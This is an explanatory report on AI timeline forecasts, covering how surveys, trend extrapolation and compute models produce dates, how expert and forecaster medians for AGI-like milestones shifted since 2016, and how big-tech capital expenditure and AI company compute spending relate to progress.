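# Forecasting AI progress over the next five to ten years, and how investment has changed the forecasts

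## What does a five-to-ten-year forecast of AI progress predict?

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when they will be able to do it, and how this will affect the economy and society. AI researchers, economists, professional forecasters and AI companies all make these forecasts, as do a few research groups that do little else. The period a forecast covers is called its forecast window. A five-to-ten-year window that starts in 2026 ends between 2031 and 2036.

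Forecasts of AI progress predict very different things. Two forecasters can name years decades apart and still agree, because they are dating different events.

### Capabilities, milestones and effects

Some forecasts are about a capability, meaning a kind of task that an AI system can complete at a stated reliability, such as doing eight-hour programming jobs correctly four times out of five. Others are about a milestone, meaning a much broader level of ability. The best-known milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches skilled humans at most or all cognitive work, though nearly everyone who predicts a date for it uses their own definition. Other forecasts are about AI's effects on things like economic growth or employment.

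The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports one panel's answers to all three kinds of question, given within three weeks in spring 2026. The institute regularly polls AI experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. The median expert forecast was 2030 for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, and 2050 for AGI. The experts gave the highest probability, 35%, to AI having an effect on society by 2040 comparable to that of electricity.

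The first two answers are twenty years apart, but they don't conflict because they forecast different things. The software tasks come from a test suite with clear instructions and clear scoring. The institute's AGI has to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because this definition covers every such occupation, if AI mastered 95 of 100 by 2032 and the last five only in 2050, AGI would arrive in 2050.

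AI's economic effects take longer to arrive than its capabilities. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that any forecast of these effects combines two forecasts, one of what the systems can do and one of how fast they spread. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and told respondents to judge only capabilities, not adoption. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Yet the median respondent in every group, including AI company staff, expected US economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in a typical official or private forecast. The economists cited slow adoption, demographics, infrastructure bottlenecks and the history of earlier general-purpose technologies.

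In medicine, for example, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often need three to five more years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use them widely. So someone can consistently expect very capable AI and an ordinary economy in the same year, though they may be wrong about how fast AI will spread. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about long-run economic outcomes comes mostly from differing views on what very capable AI would do to an economy, and less from differing views on how soon it will exist.

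### A date stands for a spread of probabilities

Serious forecasters give a probability distribution over dates rather than a single year. For example, an invented forecaster might give a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 25% by 2030, 40% by 2033, 50% by 2036, 70% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. The median of this distribution is 2036, the year by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. In this report, "expected date" always means the median. An average wouldn't work because the remaining 20% of the probability is on dates after 2100 or on "never", which has no date to average. Someone who plans only for 2036 would overlook the 25% chance that the milestone arrives by 2030.

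A conditional forecast assumes that something else holds. Suppose somebody asks this forecaster for a median date *if* the milestone arrives before 2100. The median is then the year by which the forecaster's probability reaches 40%, half of the 80% chance that the milestone arrives before 2100. That year is 2033, three years earlier than the unconditional median, although the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed. The 2050 median for AGI above is also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the chance that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists (median 80%), and then asked when that would happen if it did. Without the condition, the median would fall very roughly between 2050 and 2065. The range is rough because each figure is a median over many people's separate answers.

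The other common condition is that nobody slows AI down on purpose. Suppose the invented forecaster sees a 50% chance of a deliberate slowdown, and gives the milestone a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 without one and a 10% chance with one. The overall chance is the average, 25%. A newspaper could accurately quote the forecaster as saying either 40% or 25%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" for the dates they published in November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular forecasts, and were calling for a slowdown at the time.

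### What forecasters measure

Five quantities come up constantly.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

Algorithmic progress means better methods and data that reach the same performance with less training compute. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but does better on a range of tests.

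Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer uses four times the training compute and better methods make each operation go three times as far, effective compute grows twelvefold. Forecasters can then treat hardware and ideas as one input. Efficiency is the weaker part of the measure because nobody observes it directly. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that it grows threefold a year, but the true figure could be anything from twofold to sixfold.

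The task horizon measures AI capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and then has AI agents try the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a fitted curve then gives each agent's chance of success as a function of how long the task takes a human. The curve falls as tasks get longer, and the length at which it crosses 50% is the 50% task horizon. For OpenAI's o3, that was around 110 minutes, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). This is the time a human expert would need, and the AI may finish much faster or slower.

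A system's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to measure it. The best systems that Bengio and colleagues covered had a horizon of just over two hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 25 minutes at 80%. Newer models have raised both numbers, but a forecast that gives a horizon without the success rate is still nearly meaningless. METR (2026) also warns that a horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean every shorter task can be handed over to AI, since some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or better.

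The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model, which the research institute Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, and it stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. A combined index can remain informative after that. Its points have no natural meaning, so if one model scores 150 and another 140, we can conclude little more from the scores alone than that the first is stronger overall. Lifland and colleagues use the index to ask how much more AI speeds up software research with each extra ECI point.

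### Linear, exponential and faster

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same *amount* each year, and exponentially if it grows by the same *factor* each year. It grows faster than exponentially if that factor keeps rising. Here are invented examples of each, all starting at 1.

| Year | Linear: add 1 a year | Exponential: double each year | Faster: ×2, then ×2.2, ×2.4 and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
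| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 77 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | about 34,300 |

After two years the columns are hard to tell apart, and with noisy data it would be hopeless. After ten they describe different worlds.

Exponential growth has no turning point, but it can seem to have one on an ordinary chart, where the exponential column looks flat and then shoots up. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 512 to 1,024. On this axis the exponential column is a straight line, because its number of doublings matches the year number in every row of the table (0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10). The linear column has 0, 1, 1.6, 2, 2.6 and 3.5 doublings, so its line flattens out. The last column has 0, 1, 2.1, 3.4, 6.3 and 15.1, so its line bends upward. The slope of the straight line is the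 growth rate, which forecasters often state as a doubling time, here one year.

Growth is exponential when each period's gain is proportional to what is already there, as with interest in a bank account. It is faster than exponential if the process also raises its own growth rate, which is why people argue so much about AI that does AI research. Nothing guarantees either pattern. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI in 2030, developed with the OECD, and they consider all four plausible and give a precedent for each. Passenger aircraft speeds rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery slowed after a golden era. Computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades (Moore's law), and DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020.

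The predicted rate of progress also depends on what is measured. Across a range of tasks, multiplying training compute by ten tends to improve a model's performance by a predictable amount. If compute grows exponentially while scores rise linearly, whether "AI progress is exponential" is true depends on whether it refers to compute or scores.

### Three ways to make a forecast

The oldest method is to ask experts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for AI Impacts, a group that has run similar surveys since 2016. For a given milestone, each respondent gave three years, each with a probability that the milestone would be reached by then. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year at which the average reached 50%. The main milestone was high-level machine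 intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team asked respondents to judge when this would be feasible, ignoring adoption.

The answers depend heavily on the wording. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, and their median for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away. The other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities, and their median was 34 years away. When the question was about automating all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*, the date was about 70 years later, though the two events sound nearly identical. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. They add that being an expert in AI research does not make someone an expert in forecasting. Any single survey date is therefore hard to trust. A change between two surveys with the same wording is better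 evidence, since much of the distortion should affect both.

The second method is to extend a trend. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, starts from recent growth in compute, investment, data and electricity, examines what caused it, and assumes it will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. The report extends benchmark results in the same way, which works only for tasks on which AI has already begun to improve. Epoch AI says the method cannot predict when general intelligence will arrive, because existing benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, and more compute has so far done little to improve performance on some tasks. Breakthroughs can also raise scores faster than the trend, so Epoch AI offers its extrapolations as a minimum. For example, scores on several benchmarks jumped with reasoning models, which developers have released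 since late 2024 and train by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to work through intermediate steps before answering.

The third method models the inputs. A forecaster estimates how much effective compute a milestone needs, projects how fast effective compute will grow, and calculates the year when it will reach that level. If the milestone needs 1,000 times today's level and growth is tenfold a year, it arrives in three years. If the requirement turns out to be ten times higher, the milestone arrives only one year later. If growth is fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it arrives about 1.3 years later, and this delay is longer for more distant milestones.

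The AI Futures Project built its model this way. Its milestone is the automated coder, an AI for which the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project used to set the compute requirement from METR's task horizon, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a worker. An uplift of 1x means no help, so they track uplift minus one and extend its doublings, which take uplift from 1.25x to 1.5x, 2x, 3x and 5x, until it reaches the level they think an automated coder implies.

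A model like this has an advantage over a survey because it makes its assumptions visible, though they may still be wrong. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that when the group rebuilt its model, the date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median more than a year earlier.

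### Why five to ten years

Small differences in the assumed growth rate of training compute become large over five to ten years. If compute grows fivefold a year instead of fourfold, it is only 25% higher after one year. After five years it is about three times as high (3,125 times the starting level, compared with 1,024), and after ten it is more than nine times as high. Published projections differ for this reason. Epoch AI estimates that compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year and expects the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of those of 2025. Bengio and colleagues assume fivefold growth and project an increase of roughly 3,000 times.

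People have to make decisions now that depend on AI progress over the next five to ten years. A chip factory takes three to five years to build. The largest training runs of 2030 may need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity, and somebody has to plan the power stations and transmission lines well before then. A student who begins a medical degree in 2026 will qualify within that period. Legislators could write rules for systems that hospitals and firms will not adopt for years, or they could assume slow adoption and act too late. Most of the detailed work on chips, power and data stops at 2030, so they have much less evidence for the second half of a ten-year forecast.

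## How have the expected dates moved since 2016?

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected high-level machine intelligence in 2061, while researchers asked the same question in December 2024 expected it in 2042. The expected date moved 19 years earlier, but 2042 is still 16 years after 2026, well outside the five-to-ten-year window. The expected dates inside that window come from smaller groups of forecasters or are for other milestones.

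AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the whole series of AI Impacts surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) adds a separate survey from 2019. The website Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, and its dates below come from its list of AGI questions in late July 2026. The other dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and from the personal medians published by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

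The AI Futures Project has used several milestones, including the superhuman coder, an older version of the automated coder milestone that is slightly harder to reach. Another is the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than have the best human researchers and no AI.

| Forecaster | Date asked | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | High-level machine intelligence | 2061 |
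| 2019 survey, new respondents | 2019 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| 2019 survey, people who had also answered in 2016 | 2019 | High-level machine intelligence | 2076 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | 2059 |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 |
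| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Full automation of labour | 2098 |
| Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Lifland | December 2025 | Automated coder | 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, by the institute's definition | 2050, if before 2100 |
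| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, by the institute's definition | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| Lifland | Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 |
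| Lifland, Kokotajlo and co-authors | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Only rows with the same milestone and the same kind of forecaster show how the expected dates have moved. In the last column, 2061 is the date for machines that do everything and 2027 is the date for machines that do AI research, so the gap between them doesn't measure a change in forecasts.

### How much of the shorter wait is just time passing?

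In 2016 the researchers' expected date was 2061, 45 years away. In December 2024 it was 2042, 18 years away. The wait therefore fell by 27 years, of which 8 (about 30%) came from time passing and 19 (about 70%) from revised expectations.

The expected date moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022. It then moved by twelve years in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and by another five in the following fourteen months.

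The two-year move could easily reflect no real change in the forecasts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that turning the responses into one date takes judgement. Published values for the same round differ slightly. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives 2060 for the 2022 round where Portfolio gives 2059, and *Forecasting AI Progress* gives 2058 for the 2016 round where Portfolio gives 2061. Differences of up to three years are therefore hard to interpret, but a twelve-year difference is much too large to explain this way.

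The change in who answered is a more serious concern. AI Impacts drew about 700 respondents from two conferences in 2022, then 2,778 from six publication venues in 2023, so the forecasts moved most when the sample also changed most. The added venues serve the same research field, so they probably don't explain most of the twelve-year shift in the expected date, but they could explain some of it.

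The latest round used six venues again. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, got 2,052 responses (about 10%), and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in these venues. People at these companies tend to expect AGI sooner, so a sample with more of them would probably have given an earlier date than 2042. The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate the coding agents that changed many programmers' minds a year later.

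### Expected dates have also moved later

The 2019 survey went back to some of the people who had answered in 2016. As a group, they had expected high-level machine intelligence in 2062, but three years later they expected it in 2076. Researchers whom the 2019 survey contacted for the first time said 2060, close to the 2016 result. Many researchers already thought in 2016 that progress was accelerating, but this didn't reliably lead them to expect earlier dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, reports that 67% thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, while only 10% thought it had been faster in the first.

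An expected date around 2040 isn't new either. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a much older survey, whose answer options started at 2012. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040. The date was 2050 among leading AI authors and 2040 among people from a conference on artificial general intelligence, so the choice of respondents could move the date by ten years. The survey's milestone was easier, an AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, so its 2040 date isn't directly comparable with the 2042 date from 2024. Still, the survey shows that experts had not always expected dates as distant as those given in 2016.

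Forecasters who base their dates on inputs such as computing power have also revised them in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a December 2025 post by the AI Futures Project, reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and by 1999 had moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate, based on the computing power needed to train something like a human brain, had a median of 2050. A later model by Tom Davidson gave 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This comparison shows the effect of new data more clearly than most, because the model's structure stays the same.

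During 2025 many people in the field came to expect AGI later than they had before. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), by a podcast host at the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the mood that October. Reasoning models had generalised less than people hoped, AI agents were too unreliable for most uses, and the public saw GPT-5 as a flop although it was on the existing trend. The programmer Andrej Karpathy thought agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. That remark was about coding tools and was not a new forecast for AGI.

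Wiblin had just finished preparing an explanation of why people's expected dates were getting later when the mood reversed. He says opinion about AI has swung sharply since 2021, partly independently of changes in the technology. If he is right, a forecast collected in a given month reflects that month's mood as well as the evidence. Comparing forecasts from October 2025 with those from early 2026 would then exaggerate how much people had learned.

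By contrast, Metaculus users' expected date for "weakly general AI" was later in July 2026 than in August 2025, despite the optimism of the months in between. The question requires a single system to pass a short list of set tests, so the answer depends partly on whether anybody runs those tests on the same system and publishes the result. The site's "first general AI system" must pass a harder list that includes assembling a model car, which helps explain why its date is four years later. An aggregate that combined Metaculus with the prediction market Manifold stood at 2030 in December 2025, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

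An expected date can also move later even if the forecaster's view of the pace of progress stays the same. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone that hasn't yet been reached always has a 25% chance of arriving within the next year. The expected date is then always about 2.4 years ahead, so it moves one year later with each year that passes without the milestone. This effect is small for a date 40 years off and large for one that is two years off.

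### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project changes its dates more often than anyone else in the table and explains the changes in more detail. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The model behind the scenario gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own estimate was 2030, because he expected the model to contain mistakes that made its dates too early.

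The rebuilt model of December 2025 gave 2032, and the change came more from its new assumptions than from AI's progress since April. Lifland's own forecast was very wide, with a 10% chance of the automated coder arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. With his inputs the model gave late 2030, and he added over a year for unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data. His expected date had moved by about two years since April, while the model's had moved by three to five.

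Three months later, Kokotajlo returned to his earlier forecast of mid-2030. AI Futures Project attributed the April revision partly to newly tested models, which had kept METR's task horizon on its fast recent trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% task horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months per doubling. His date moved by about a year and a half in total, so on this simple calculation his judgement of a single model accounted for over a third of the change.

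In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues said their dates had become slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, a co-author publishing a forecast for the first time, had a model that gave a 70% chance of the automated coder arriving by January 2030. He thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

Before the August post, the forecasters had not been clear whether they were predicting what would happen, including any government action to slow AI down, or what would happen if development went as fast as the technology allowed. Starting with that post, they all forecast the second. Some had already been doing so, but for the others, part of the difference between their forecasts before and after August could come from the new assumption.

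The November revision was much larger. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, as thezvi quotes him in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance before 2029, so his forecast moved by at least a year. After METR reported on how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up implied by its figures was running five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) misreported this widely repeated figure as the amount by which the project had brought its dates forward.

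The authors estimated the date in several ways, most of which gave 2027. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles gave late 2027, and extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. When the authors kept only the runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. These four results are not independent confirmations, because they share much of the same data from one company. The authors published in a hurry and said that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

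Three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they now inferred. Either something very surprising had happened or the model had been overconfident. If it was overconfident in August, it could also be overconfident in November, and progress could be faster or slower than it predicted. The blogger thezvi agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought some people were treating a real possibility as the expected outcome.

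Several other well-known forecasters became more alarmed in the same weeks, including Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, and Cotra, who now works at METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes their circle as a small world in which the most extreme predictions are still outliers. It also reports that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence in METR's report. Five people revising their dates after reading the same partly redacted document is much weaker evidence than five people revising after separate investigations.

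### What laboratory leaders have said

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told reporters in March 2025 that human-level AI was five to ten years away, or between 2030 and 2035. Leaders at rival companies have named earlier years. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 post describes Anthropic and OpenAI as the most extreme of the AI companies, with dates like 2027 and 2028. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at 2027–2029, based on a 2024 blog post, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 2028–2030, based on various statements. None of these ranges comes with a probability. Hassabis's "five to ten years" might be a median with a margin on either side, or it might be the point by which he would be surprised not to have human-level AI, so it can't go into the table as an expected date.

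These leaders have a financial interest in predicting early dates. Their companies need a lot of capital, and investors will pay more for a company that might automate most office work in three years than for one that might do so in thirty. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, within weeks of the METR report, and rose 17% above their offer price. The Business Times says some of the people giving warnings may be exaggerating to gain funding or relevance.

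Exaggeration also has risks for them. Customers, staff and journalists will remember a date only two years away, and a company with public shareholders can face lawsuits over misleading claims. Early dates also strengthen the case for restricting the companies. Lifland and colleagues concluded from theirs that the whole industry should pause, which a company would not want its investors to read.

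The commercial motive doesn't explain why the companies disagree, either. Google DeepMind competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for the same customers and researchers, but Hassabis gave later dates. In April 2026, AI Futures Project reported that some company researchers whom its authors respect were predicting early dates in private as well as in public, which makes pure salesmanship less likely. The researchers could still be wrong, because they spend their days on coding and machine learning, where AI is at its best, and may overestimate how well it does elsewhere. The project gives their views only a little weight, which seems about right.

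### How the definition and the wording change the answer

The AI Impacts surveys provide the clearest evidence that wording matters. AI Impacts asks about both high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to do every task, and full automation of labour. It defines the latter as the point at which, for any occupation, somebody could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence.

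In December 2024, respondents expected machines to manage every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. This 56-year gap is narrower than in 2023 but still unexplained. One plausible reason is that "every task" makes people think of things AI already does, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons, priests and plumbers.

The two dates haven't always moved together. *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, a prediction-market question, cites AI Impacts' own paper for the full-automation dates from previous surveys: 2138 in 2016, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, then, the date for every occupation moved 26 years later, while the date for every task moved two years earlier. Anyone could have cited the same survey as proof that researchers were becoming either more or less optimistic about AI's progress. Since 2022 both dates have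 moved sharply earlier, which is better evidence of a recent shift than a change in either one alone.

Differences in wording also make comparisons between surveys unreliable. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is easier to meet than high-level machine intelligence in most respects, mainly because it leaves out physical work, so AGI should come sooner. But the institute's experts said 2050, even assuming that AGI arrives this century, while AI Impacts' respondents had said 2042 for high-level machine intelligence more than a year earlier. This doesn't show that experts became more pessimistic between the surveys, because different people answered different questions.

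Under a looser definition of AGI, the expected date can be as early as the present. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, reports a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The median respondent therefore expected it between about 2029 and 2031. The sample is small, and more than half of the respondents also thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, which is hard to reconcile with such early dates.

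Forecast dates also depend on whether the question is about what AI *could* do or what it *does*. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point. Adding two medians is only a rough guide to the median of the sum, but it suggests that his median date for AI doing half of all knowledge work would be in the mid-2040s, rather than 2034.

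## How does money turn into more capable AI?

Spending on AI rose sharply in 2023, around the time surveyed researchers began to expect high-level machine intelligence much sooner. Whether the spending could explain that change depends on what it buys, which is mostly computing power. Companies use this computing power to develop new models and to run finished ones for customers.

### What the companies spend and earn

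Capital expenditure is a company's spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent a combined $162 billion in 2022 and $448 billion in 2025, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. Their spending grew by an average of 40% a year, but nearly all of the growth came after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the spending in the companies' filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025 and found growth of 72% a year, with a 90% confidence range of 66% to 78%.

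Not all of this spending is on AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The companies don't disclose how much goes to AI, though their managers say on earnings calls that AI is driving the growth.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the group, excluding Oracle, spent over $210 billion in that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites a Financial Times figure of $207 billion. Nearly all of the difference is in the Amazon figures, where Fitzgerald includes finance leases (long leases that work much like purchases).

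In January, the four companies planned to spend a total of at least $640 billion in 2026. Their planned spending rose to about $725 billion after first-quarter results, according to a Financial Times count, and was $720–740 billion in October. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* calculated that the trend implied $770 billion in 2026 for the four companies and Oracle, but predicted that actual spending would be lower. Oracle would now need to spend only $30–50 billion for the five companies to match the trend.

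The companies have not yet given spending figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four are likely to spend $1 trillion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, an Italian news article, reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion. If the bank counted the same companies, the top of its estimate would mean growth of about 60%, slower than in 2026.

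| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | about $250 billion | about $410 billion | $720–740 billion planned |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | about $7 billion | about $17 billion | about $50 billion committed |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $6 billion | over $20 billion | nearly $70 billion in September, unconfirmed |
| Anthropic's revenue | $0.39 billion | $4.6 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months |

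OpenAI hasn't published full accounts. Epoch AI estimated the company's 2024 compute spending from press reports. The later compute figures also come from Epoch AI, which describes the 2026 commitment as roughly triple the 2025 budget. OpenAI's finance chief gave the revenue figures for 2024 and 2025, and Axios reported the latest one from unnamed sources. Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year, so for a fast-growing company it is well above what customers paid over the past twelve months.

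Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it had to publish accounts before selling shares, which it did in its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October. US rules require an auditor to check the full-year accounts in the filing, but part-year figures are usually unaudited. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, so revenue grew more than a hundredfold over the next two years. Revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

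### Where each dollar goes

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure investment on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the other 35% on data centres, which last between seven and forty years. A company that stopped buying servers would therefore still own useful buildings, but its chips would soon be out of date.

Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Capital expenditure is therefore a poor measure of what leading developers spend on research. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development in 2025 was about $9 billion, according to Epoch AI. That is about 2% of the five large companies' capital expenditure that year.

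Anthropic gets most of its computing power from other companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its payments help cover what those companies spent on chips and buildings, so adding its compute bill to their capital expenditure would count the same equipment twice. It also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so capacity it contracts for in late 2026 may not be used for training until 2028.

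*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, published by Tom's Hardware, estimates from the company's accounts how it used its compute.

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
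| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

The share of Anthropic's compute going to customers fell even though its revenue rose fourteenfold. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides compute between training and research, and the research category also includes staff using Claude for their own work. Customers wanted more compute than the company had, so the split partly reflects a choice to keep some capacity for research when it could have sold it.

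Most research compute goes on experiments. Before committing to a large training run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs that produced released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares were estimated at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had just published accounts.

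These percentages are shares of cost. Final runs account for a larger share of the computing operations, since chips sit idle more often during experiments because jobs fail or researchers have to look at one result before starting the next test. The estimates for the Chinese companies also have wide error bars, but all three figures would have to be badly wrong for final runs to be the main expense.

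If Anthropic divided its research compute as OpenAI did in 2024, about 6 cents of each dollar it spent on compute in early 2026 went to the final training of released models. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two companies in different years, but it illustrates how little of a developer's spending appears in the training compute of the model it releases.

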